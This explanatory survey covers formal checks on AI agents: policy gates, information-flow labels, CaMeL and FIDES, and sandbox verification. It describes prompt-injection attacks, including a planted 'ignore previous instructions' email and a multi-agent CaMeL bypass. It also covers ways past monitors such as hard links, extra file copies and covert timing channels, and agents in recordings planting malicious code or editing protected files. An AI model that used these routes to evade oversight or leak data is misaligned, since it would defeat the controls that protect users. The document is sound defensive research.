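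On the Cedar designers' example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cedar also decided individual requests 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA, another authorization language, and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, a popular and more general one. The designers ran these tests themselves on three small applications, but the gaps are large.

The proofs are about Cedar as its designers define it, but applications run an implementation written in the programming language Rust. To check that the two agree, the designers modelled Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and they continually compare the model's outputs with the Rust program's on random inputs. These tests have found nearly two dozen bugs, but they cannot establish that the two always agree. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) provides that assurance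 by generating C code along with a machine-checked proof that the code matches the rule. Its method works only for a narrower language than Cedar, and the paper acknowledges that both approaches only change what has to be trusted.

### Rules that count

Cedar's analysis covers one request at a time. Ray examines rules about sequences of actions, which need memory, and when a tool can determine whether such a rule would ever block anything. This check is useful because a rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake.

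Rules can't always be analysed if they can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters can simulate any computer. To double the number in one counter, for example, the machine repeatedly subtracts one from it and adds two to the other, until the first reaches zero. Because the machine can multiply and divide by small numbers in this way, one counter can hold a computer's entire memory while the other serves as scratch space. A rule could therefore carry out one step of a program each time the agent acts, and block the agent if the program halts. To decide whether such rules can ever block the agent, the tool would have to solve the halting problem.

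The question becomes decidable if counters only go up and rules compare them only with constants. Ray proves that deciding it then takes polynomial space, meaning that the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the rules, though the time can grow much faster. Each counter can stop just above its highest limit, as in a finite-state gate. The rule for one recipient must never depend on another recipient's counter, so the procedure has to follow only one recipient, even if the assistant pays thousands of people. The search is therefore finite, and the procedure does not have to store every combination it visits.

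Many everyday rules fit these restrictions:

- log in before opening an account
- transfer at most a fixed amount to each recipient
- stay within a daily quota, given a clock the agent cannot influence
- send nothing after the user revokes access

Ray's analysable class excludes rules that compare two counters, even if both only go up. One could count additions and the other subtractions, so the pair would behave like a single counter that can also go down. The rule that total refunds must never exceed total payments is therefore outside the class, although a gate can easily enforce it.

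### How rule-based gates perform on agents

Several groups have tested gates on τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks involve an airline or a shop. The agent receives a written policy and can change a database through tools.

AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a common point of comparison. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a gate called Agent-C with a more expressive language. Its rules can refer to earlier calls and to data held by the tools. One rule allows the agent to look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. An SMT solver checks the calls. If the model's weights are public, the solver can check a call while the model is still writing it, so that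 the model regenerates only the offending part. Agent-C's designers report that average compliance on such models was 38 per cent without guardrails, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. They point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data an agent reads or changes.

The Python gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* read the database as well as the proposed call. Before a cancellation, for example, a gate checks the fare, the time since booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the cancellation is not allowed, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

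*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it acts. The plan is a diagram of steps and conditions, much like a finite-state machine with variables. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every path through the plan complies with the policy and that the agent cannot get stuck. If the check fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. A separate monitor still examines every call during the run, because the agent may depart from its plan or the verification may be incomplete.

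A fourth study, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), ran 2,160 episodes with and without gates but found no significant reduction in forbidden database changes. However, a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, made the gates' decisions after reading a shortened version of the conversation.

| Study | What decides | Test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | Solver applying formal rules | Airline and shop, GPT-5 | 66.1% of tasks completed in compliance | 70.6% |
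| *Reason Less, Verify More* | Python conditions on the database | Airline, gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% of tasks completed | 42.0% |
| He and colleagues | Verified plan and monitor | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% of tasks completed in compliance | 88.0% |
| Im | Language model reading a digest | Airline and shop, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini | Forbidden change in 11.1% of episodes | No significant reduction |

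### Why the results differ

The most important difference is the information the gates received. Im's verifier received at most the last 20 messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one episode, a customer wanted a permissible change to an order, but the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool's output, so the verifier never received it. The verifier repeatedly rejected the change, and the system eventually ended the conversation. In another episode, the verifier's input left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. A fixed rule that looks up the order's status in the database would not have this problem.

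The gates also had little to prevent in the shop, where forbidden changes occurred in only 0.8 per cent of episodes without gates, compared with 19.3 per cent for the airline. In one airline comparison, 11 matched episodes had a forbidden change only without gates, and 4 had one only with gates. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the gates had no effect. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt gates with fixed rules, though it shows that a badly built gate can obstruct legitimate work.

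*Reason Less, Verify More* found a similar contrast between the two settings. On the airline tasks, 78 per cent of the agent's failures were silent errors in the database. On the shop tasks, the tools themselves refuse many forbidden requests, so the gates mostly duplicated existing checks. Success on the shop tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the decline came from a programming error in a gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

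On the airline tasks, the improvement held up in 15 new attempts per task, and the share of tasks that the agent completed on all five original attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A newer model, gpt-5.2, also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gate solved it in all 16 attempts, because the gate relied on the database, while agents without it succeeded at most once. However, the designers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks the gates were written for. They also let a call go through if its gate crashes, which avoids some false blocks but makes the gate unsound.

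After a checker blocks an unsafe action, the agent still needs a safe way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. He and colleagues address this by using the verified plan to show the agent which steps it can still take. In their tests with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, an unverified plan gave 44 per cent compliant success, with 13 violations. Verification and a library of reusable sub-plans raised success to 50 per cent but left 12 violations. Only the monitor brought violations to zero, and success rose to 60 per cent.

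Plans can also cover some rules that a gate cannot. One policy in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate cannot make the agent do this, but Dafny can check that every path to completion includes that step, and the system checks for unfinished obligations at the end.

An airline task using GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents with SOTERIA and 3.1 cents without guardrails. On a set of longer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6 per cent with SOTERIA and 30.2 per cent without guardrails, although fewer than half of the tasks it completed without guardrails complied with the policy.

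SOTERIA achieved 100 per cent compliance, which He and colleagues measured against the same formal rules that the monitor enforced. This is good evidence that the monitor works, but it cannot show whether somebody translated a rule wrongly or left one out.

### Translating a written policy into rules

He and colleagues had a language model draft the formal rules, then went through each policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formal counterpart. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. When they audited the results, they still found more rules to correct and some to add.

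Error rates for unaided models vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language kept the original meaning. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on access policies in which models without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy 45.8 per cent of the time, and reasoning models did so 93.7 per cent of the time. The result for reasoning models is encouraging, but about one policy in sixteen was still wrong, which is a high rate if nobody knows which policies are affected.

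People make such mistakes too. One of the hand-written Python gates was meant to stop agents from charging wrongly for baggage, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were required by the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks. Both gates apply their rules with perfect consistency, but this doesn't help if the rule is wrong.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns an agent's instructions into Cedar policies, and a fixed program rejects those that have invalid syntax, do not fit the schema or contradict one another. But a policy can pass these tests and still give access to the wrong people. Vatsa and colleagues contrast such errors with memory errors, which automated tools can often find because the program crashes. A program that lets one user read another's records runs without crashing,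 and the access is a defect only if someone intended to prevent it.

Their system, AutoCedar, therefore establishes what people meant before it writes the policy. A model turns each requirement into a short Cedar condition, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer may be a person or another language model. The program combines the approved conditions into floors, which describe requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. The solver then checks that every request r within the scope of the rules satisfies

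Floor(r) → Allowed(r) → Ceiling(r)

where → means "implies". If the policy fails, the model receives a counterexample and tries again, but it cannot change the floors or ceilings. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In another test, with requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, it decided 268 of 270 requests correctly. A further 46 requests could not be tested, because the schema it had built had no way to express them.

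The solver cannot correct a mistake that the reviewer has approved. In the paper's main example, a musician shares an album and writes that "band members may download any track". A model might give each user a role and let anyone with the role "band member" download the album, including members of other bands. If the reviewer accepts this, the floors and ceilings will contain the same error, and the solver will confirm that the policy matches them. AutoCedar also does not check actions that the requirements don't cover, so it would not detect a stray rule that permits one.

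### Moving the difficult part elsewhere

Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that a language built for analysis may be too weak for common uses. When programmers cannot express a rule in it, they will probably write the missing part in ordinary code. The 500-dollar cap already works this way in Cedar, since the application has to calculate the total. In Agent-C, the rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card calls a separate function to compare payment methods. In the extreme case, a policy could permit whatever the application approves. A solver could analyse that policy easily, but the analysis would not show what the application approves.

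A limited language still separates what people can prove from what they have to check in some other way. For the cap, the solver treats the reported total as an unknown number, so it can prove that Cedar never allows a transfer if the reported total plus the amount exceeds 500 dollars, whatever the rest of the application does. The code that calculates the total becomes part of the trusted base, but it is short, and engineers can test it or prove it correct separately. If the whole rule were in Python, they could not count on an automatic answer to any of these questions.

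How much programmers lose depends on how often they need such outside code. Cutler and colleagues expressed two of OpenFGA's own example applications in Cedar, and every policy passed Cedar's validator. That is a small sample, and Cedar's designers have also had to extend the language, for instance by adding IP addresses and decimal numbers. They can do this safely as long as each addition has a translation that the solver can always handle. A pair of counters that policies could raise, lower and test for zero would have no such translation.

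## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

If a gate has a record of where text came from, it can often enforce Ray's rule about emailing personal information without the judge it would otherwise need to recognise such information. Suppose an administrator marks the customer database as confidential before the assistant starts work. The gate can then treat everything the assistant derives from the database as confidential, whatever it looks like. Such a mark is called a label, a tag that records how secret or trustworthy data is. People have to assign the first labels and can get them wrong, but the checker then updates the labels by fixed rules.

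### How labels combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sets out rules for where labelled data may flow. A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The simplest system has two labels, with public ⊑ confidential but not the reverse. The relation has to be transitive, because a program that may move data from A to B and from B to C can get it from A to C in two steps, so banning the direct move would achieve nothing.

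The join of two labels, A ⊔ B, is the lowest label that both A and B may flow to. For example, public ⊔ confidential is confidential. When a program computes a value from several inputs, the value gets the join of their labels:

label(f(a₁, …, aₙ)) = label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ)

The checker labels a result using only the labels of its inputs. It applies this rule whether the program adds the inputs, translates them or encrypts them, so it never has to interpret the data. The drawback is that a count of the customers in the database gets the same label as their names and addresses.

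Some destinations have a fixed label. An outside web address is always labeled public, so the checker blocks any data with a higher label from going there. A scratch file's label can change, so the checker allows the write and raises the file's label to match the data's.

Labels can also be more detailed than "public" and "confidential". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read a document. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dina another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both. Trust labels combine in the same way, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Anything derived partly from an untrusted web page is untrusted, because whoever wrote the page may have influenced it. A single label can record both secrecy and trust.

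### The same command, allowed and then denied

A gate called Tether applies these rules to agents that run shell commands. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a paper from Google DeepMind, illustrate it with a file that holds a company's server inventory. The inventory has the label Sensitive and all other files are Public. The agent may read the inventory, and it may upload status reports to api.github.com, but the inventory must not go there. The agent proposes three commands:

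| Command | Action Tether infers | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, api.github.com) | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, api.github.com) | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The upload commands are identical, so no rule that checks only the command could distinguish them. A gate with one bit of memory, which blocks all uploads once the agent has touched the inventory, would stop the leak but also block uploads of unrelated public files. With labels, the agent can still upload those files. If it passes the inventory through a chain of temporary files, each copy keeps the label, so one rule covers a chain of any length. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon language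 for writing rules that check a log of past events. A Dogwood rule must list each step of the chain, so an agent can evade it by making one more copy.

To apply the rules, the gate has to know what a command does, and the text of the command may not reveal that. A command that runs a Python script could read or send anything. Tether therefore gives each command a trial run:

1. The command runs in a sandbox. Its changes to files go into a temporary layer on top of the real ones, and a local proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
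2. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file, read it, write to it or connect to another machine.
3. A component called Isolate translates the system calls into a vocabulary of 11 actions. If a process reads the inventory and then writes to the report, Isolate infers a copy from one to the other.
4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels of any files it affects.
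5. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them. The proxy forwards or drops each network request on the basis of the actions so far.

The agent's working memory has a label too. If a command prints the inventory to the screen, the agent has read it, and anything the agent writes afterwards is labeled at least Sensitive. The copy command in the example does not have this effect, because the agent only named the files.

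System calls do not show what happens to data inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only the date. This rule causes some false blocks, but without it the monitor could miss real flows.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor and its policy language in Lean, the proof language that Cedar's designers also used, and proved seven statements about their policy. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's working memory if none is there at the start. The proofs cover action sequences of any length, but they assume that Isolate's translation is correct. If Isolate misses one way of copying a file, the label will be too low and the monitor will allow the upload. An agent instructed to get around an early version succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, partly because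 Isolate did not follow hard links, which give one file a second name. Two revisions later the success rate was zero, although the test had only ten tasks.

### Results on recorded coding tasks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings of agents on two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In some recordings the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

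| Checker | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs. In 50 of them the agent edited a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, although the task had not asked for it. In 7 it contacted a host that the task had not declared. The agent broke the written policy in these 57 runs, so they are not false blocks in the strict sense. Tether blocked the other 17, about 1 per cent of harmless runs, because of commands such as a search through every file on the disk. Such a search opens secret files too, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

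The perfect detection rate covers only recordings in which Tether could model every action. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark recordings, so it might make more mistakes on new tasks.

They judged 28.2 per cent of the other replayable recordings on MonitoringBenchHonest, and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena, to be beyond any formal monitor, because someone would have to read the content to see the harm, as when an agent plants malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. A further 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether does not track data inside these, but it can detect their use and either block it or ask the user. Blocking would also stop agents that need a database for legitimate work. Attacks on the operating system's kernel and escapes from the sandbox are outside the guarantee.

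### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Secrecy labels control what leaves a system, and trust labels help with prompt injection, in which someone tries to steer an agent by planting text in material it reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains a command to ignore previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. A language model receives the request and the emails as one stream of text. Developers can train it to ignore planted instructions but cannot guarantee that it will.

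CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses two models to keep the request and the emails apart. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and checks each tool call against the policy.

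The planted instruction can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anyone opened the emails. If the program contains a branch, such as "if the manager is away, send it to her deputy", untrusted text may influence which branch runs but cannot create a new one.

A program written in advance is awkward when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose one action at a time, as ordinary agents do. FIDES labels the model's context, which is all the text the model has received so far. Adding an untrusted email would make the context untrusted, and the policy would then block consequential actions such as sending messages. So FIDES stores the email in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can tell a tool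 to send the variable's contents to a manager without receiving them itself. FIDES hides only the parts of a tool's result that would make the context's label more restrictive, so the model still receives trusted details.

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text says. To create a calendar entry for any meeting request in a user's inbox, for example, the model must first check whether there is one. FIDES can send that question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a single yes or no, and a policy may allow such answers. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into one bit. Twenty such answers can carry twenty bits, however, so a careful policy would also limit their number.

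*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another variation, in which the model that reads untrusted text may also use tools. Labels restrict which tools it can call after reading any untrusted text.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o as the model and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none succeeded after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy permitted.

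With no attacks, an ordinary agent without checks completed 84 per cent of tasks, averaged over the four settings. Adding policy checks alone reduced this to 42 per cent, while FIDES completed 50 per cent, about 34 percentage points fewer than the agent without checks. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, uses the basic agent with policy checks as the baseline. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 41 per cent of travel booking tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with OpenAI's o1.

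Some of the loss is unavoidable under such a policy. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to pay a bill, and the policy forbids this. A user who trusts the file would have to label it as trusted.

The share of tasks an agent can complete under CaMeL depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces figures from the original CaMeL paper, in which CaMeL completed 74.3 per cent of AgentDojo's travel tasks with o4-mini-high but only 1.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks and the design were the same, so the difference must have come largely from how well each model could work within the restrictions. One attack in 963 succeeded with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini.

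Later measurements are mixed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL, in an adapted run of its released code, stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The adaptation may explain part of CaMeL's low completion rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark in which several agents divide the work. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off the policies on data, so these drops reflect only the effect of writing the program in advance. They also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the privileged model has to write code for results it will never receive.

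Strong models may still need this protection. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL in another of their tests, but those attacks were fixed in advance, and real attackers adapt. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

### When one agent instructs another

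The guarantee depends on the interpreter correctly tracking which text is untrusted, and this can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. A database agent fetched the records and a coordinating agent had them summarised, both following their programs. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request from the coordinator as a trusted instruction from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text as part of the request and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

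The labels were correct inside each agent but were lost when data passed between agents. The paper proves that if agents can include tool results in their requests, then in any system of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source, untrusted text can shape the plan for at least one user request.

The remedy is to split each request into an instruction and a set of variables. An extended interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It sends the variables, with their labels, to the receiving agent but hides them from that agent's privileged model. On an AgentDojo variant with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with the extended interpreter.

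### Why "no influence" is not a property of one run

People who label data as secret usually want it to have no influence on anything an outsider can observe, which is stricter than a ban on copying it. Computer scientists call this requirement noninterference. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it, because it depends on comparing several runs.

Noninterference cannot be a rule that accepts or rejects each run on its own. Suppose an agent knows a secret bit and publishes one bit. An agent that always publishes 0 leaks nothing, and neither does one that always publishes 1, so such a rule would have to accept every run of both. Together, those runs cover all four combinations of secret and published bit, so the rule would also have to accept every run of an agent that publishes the secret itself.

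Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the general form. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. A rule about single runs is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system complies if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible. A simplified version of one of their examples requires that, for all runs t and t′ in T,

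public inputs of t = public inputs of t′ ⇒ public outputs of t = public outputs of t′

A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs. Clarkson and Schneider give one much like the ban on email after a confidential read: a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This keeps the file's contents off the network, because they cannot influence anything before the read, and nothing goes out after it. But it also blocks an agent that reads the file and then sends a message it would have sent anyway. That message reveals nothing about the file, so if the goal was noninterference, the block is a false positive. The gate cannot avoid this error, because doing so would require knowing what the agent would have sent if the file had been different.

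Labels make the rule less strict, since it then blocks only data that may have come from the file. Much of this advantage disappears with language models, because any word a model writes may depend on anything in its context. The safe course is to give the model's output the join of all the labels in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, where everything soon carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. FIDES delays this by keeping data out of the context.

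Others try to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) present a tool that follows data through paraphrases, decisions and stored memories, and they found that it detected flows substantially better than FIDES. The tool works as an offline audit, so it does not stop an action before it takes effect. Estimates also lose the certainty of simple labels, because a wrong estimate could let a secret out.

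### Flows that labels miss

Although labels are often too strict, simple label tracking can also be too lax. Denning discusses a small program by J. S. Fenton that copies a secret without ever raising the label of the copy. Here a is a secret that is either true or false, and b and c start out public:

1. Set b and c to false.
2. If a is false, set c to true.
3. If c is false, set b to true.

If a is true, step 2 does nothing, so c remains false and public. Step 3 then sets b to true, and b remains public because it depended only on c. If a is false, step 2 sets c to true and raises its label to secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so b remains false and public. In both cases, b equals a and is labeled public. The leak happens through an assignment the program skipped, so a checker that updates labels only when data moves misses it.

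Denning calls this an implicit flow. Her solution has a compiler read the program before it runs, find every variable that either outcome of a test could change, and insert instructions that raise those variables' labels whichever outcome occurs. This works when the program's text is available, but a language model's choices aren't written out as program text that a compiler could read.

FIDES does not control implicit flows. An agent that has read a confidential file might call one of two harmless services depending on what it found. Neither call contains confidential text, but anyone who can see which service the agent called learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues decided against noninterference because it would in effect forbid every publicly visible action after a confidential read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an agent can make such leaks efficient, and develops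 a programming language for agents whose labels cover choices as well as data. The language's guarantee still allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes. Tether's designers also say it cannot precisely control implicit flows.

### Covert channels and limits on output

Even a checker that tracked every choice would cover only the outputs it knows about. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else owns, and describes how the program could leak the data to its owner. It could write a file or send a message, which the system can block. It could encode the data in the bill that the owner receives. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can decode the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called a route like this last one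 a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. The signal may be faint and noisy, but a suitable code gets the data through as long as the program has some effect on the machine's speed.

A program can leak data even through the operations the gate refuses. Denning points out that it could convey a number by attempting that many forbidden operations, if the program's owner can read the record of aborted operations.

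Completely isolating the program would close all these channels, but Lampson thought this impractical. The alternative is to fix in advance what each channel will carry, for instance by agreeing on the bill beforehand, or by slowing the program down so that its effect on the machine follows a set pattern. This can take a lot of resources, and he saw no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. If the customer can accept some leakage, limiting how much a channel can carry takes fewer resources.

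Suppose a gate lets an agent send one message an hour, exactly on the hour, from a fixed list of k messages, where silence counts as one of them. After n hours, an observer has received one of at most kⁿ possible sequences, so the messages can convey at most n × log₂ k bits, whatever code the agent uses. With two possible messages, that is 24 bits a day. At that rate, a one-gigabyte file would take about 900,000 years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take less than six days, and some secrets, such as whether a merger is going ahead, need only one bit.

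The gate needs only a clock, a counter and the list. It does not have to identify secrets or interpret messages. The messages must leave at fixed times, because if the agent could choose the second at which each one left, the timing alone could carry almost 12 bits an hour. The limit does not cover channels that bypass the gate, such as the load on a processor that the agent shares with other programs.

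## Checking program code before it runs

Tether has to give a command a trial run to find out what it does. A designer who controls the format of the code can instead make authors write programs in a form that lets a small checker establish, from the text alone, that they stay within certain limits. The checker rejects everything else, including many harmless programs. It works the same way whoever wrote the code, even a stranger on the internet or an AI system.

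Software fault isolation applies this idea to machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. It confines an untrusted program to its own part of memory by adding instructions around risky operations, and a checker confirms that none are missing. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google used the method to let a browser run machine code from any website. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues later built a new checker for Native Client out of finite-state machines and proved that it enforces Google's policy (*RockSalt*, 2012).

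### The sandbox policy

A Native Client program may read and write only its own data region, and may execute only the code in a separate region, which nothing can change while the program runs. It must not use certain instructions, such as system calls. It may communicate with the browser only through fixed entry points.

On the 32-bit x86 processors that the first version supported, segment registers hold the limits of the code and data regions, and the processor stops any access outside those regions. The checker therefore mainly has to make sure that the program never changes or overrides these registers and contains no forbidden instruction.

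A checker that reads an x86 program from start to finish can miss instructions, because x86 instructions vary in length and a jump can land in the middle of one. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register. If a jump lands on the second byte, the processor executes CD 80, which is a system call on Linux.

Direct jumps have their destination written in the code, so a checker can look it up. Indirect jumps take it from a register, which could hold any number by the time the program gets there, and no procedure can predict that number for every program. Native Client's designers avoided the question by restricting the form of the code:

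1. Starting from the first byte, the whole program must divide into permitted instructions.
2. An instruction must start at every 32nd byte.
3. Immediately before each indirect jump, a masking instruction must round the destination down to a multiple of 32.
4. The masking instruction and its jump must lie in the same 32-byte block.
5. A direct jump must land on the start of an instruction, and that instruction must not be an indirect jump.

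If the register holds 1,005, masking changes it to 992, which is 31 × 32. The checker doesn't need the original number, because every multiple of 32 is the start of an instruction it has already examined. A faulty program may still jump to the wrong instruction, but only to one the checker has examined.

### An accepted jump and a rejected one

RockSalt uses three finite-state machines. One recognises permitted instructions that do not jump, another recognises direct jumps, and the third recognises a masking instruction followed by an indirect jump. Each machine is a lookup table, and the largest has 61 states.

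Suppose the program contains the bytes 83 E0 E0 FF E0. The machine for masked jumps goes through them as follows:

| Byte | What the machine has recognised so far |
|---|---|
| 83 | An instruction that might be a mask |
| E0 | It applies to the register EAX |
| E0 | It rounds EAX down to a multiple of 32 |
| FF | A jump or call might follow |
| E0 | A jump to the address in EAX: accept |

Suppose the program contains only the last two bytes, FF E0, without the mask. The machine for masked jumps fails on the first byte. The other two also fail, because the instruction is a jump and its destination is not written in the code. RockSalt therefore rejects the whole program. This is a false block if EAX would always have held a safe address.

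A short C routine runs the machines. It starts at the first byte, marks it as a valid jump target, and tries each machine in turn. When one accepts, the routine moves past the matched bytes and repeats. It also records the destination of every direct jump. At the end, it checks that each of these destinations and every multiple of 32 is marked.

The routine enforces the last two rules by marking only the first byte of a masked jump. Suppose the mask occupies bytes 29 to 31 and the jump starts at byte 32. Another indirect jump could land on byte 32 and skip the mask, but byte 32 has no mark, so the final check fails. A direct jump to byte 32 fails for the same reason.

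Only the part of the routine that recognises instructions is finite-state, because storing the marks and destinations takes memory proportional to the program's length. The routine still makes one pass through the code and one through the marks, so it always finishes.

### What the proof covers

Morrisett and colleagues proved that every program RockSalt accepts stays in its sandbox however long it runs, provided the browser loads it with separate code and data regions and the right values in the segment registers. The proof is by induction. At every step, those registers keep their values and the code stays as the checker read it. After one instruction, or two for a masked jump, the program is again at a place that the checker marked as valid.

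The proof depends on the accuracy of a model of the x86 processor that the team wrote in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Joseph Tassarotti, one of the students on the team, said in Harvard SEAS's *NaCl to give way to RockSalt* (2012) that the proof was "only as good as this model". The model covers a subset of the instructions and leaves out floating-point arithmetic, interrupts and programs with several threads. To check its accuracy, the team compared it with a real processor on more than 10 million executed instructions. They also tried to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions, but the attempt failed because they had copied one bit wrongly in a rare form of a common instruction.

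The proof does not cover the C routine either. The team verified about 80 lines of Coq, translated them by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C, and tested the result against Google's checker on over two thousand small programs. Google's checker had about 600 statements, though it also handled floating-point instructions. A contest run by Google showed that early versions of its checker had bugs attackers could exploit.

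RockSalt checks about a million instructions a second. An earlier system for ARM processors, which constructed a proof for each program, took about 2.5 hours on a 300-instruction program. RockSalt is faster mainly because Morrisett and colleagues did the difficult reasoning once, about the tables, so checking a new program only requires looking up its bytes in them.

Yee and colleagues found that the restrictions also slowed programs by about 5 per cent on average and 12 per cent in the worst case. The padding that aligns instructions made one program 57.5 per cent larger. Ordinary compiled programs fail the check, but developers can usually fix this by recompiling them with a modified compiler. An 11,000-line video decoder needed about twenty extra lines. Users do not have to trust the compiler, because the checker examines its output.

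In *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead*, Emamdoost and McCamant (2018) later relaxed the alignment rules. They let an instruction cross a block boundary if no unsafe instruction could start at the crossing point. This cut running time by 8.6 per cent on average on 32-bit processors, but they had to modify the checker and extend the Coq proof.

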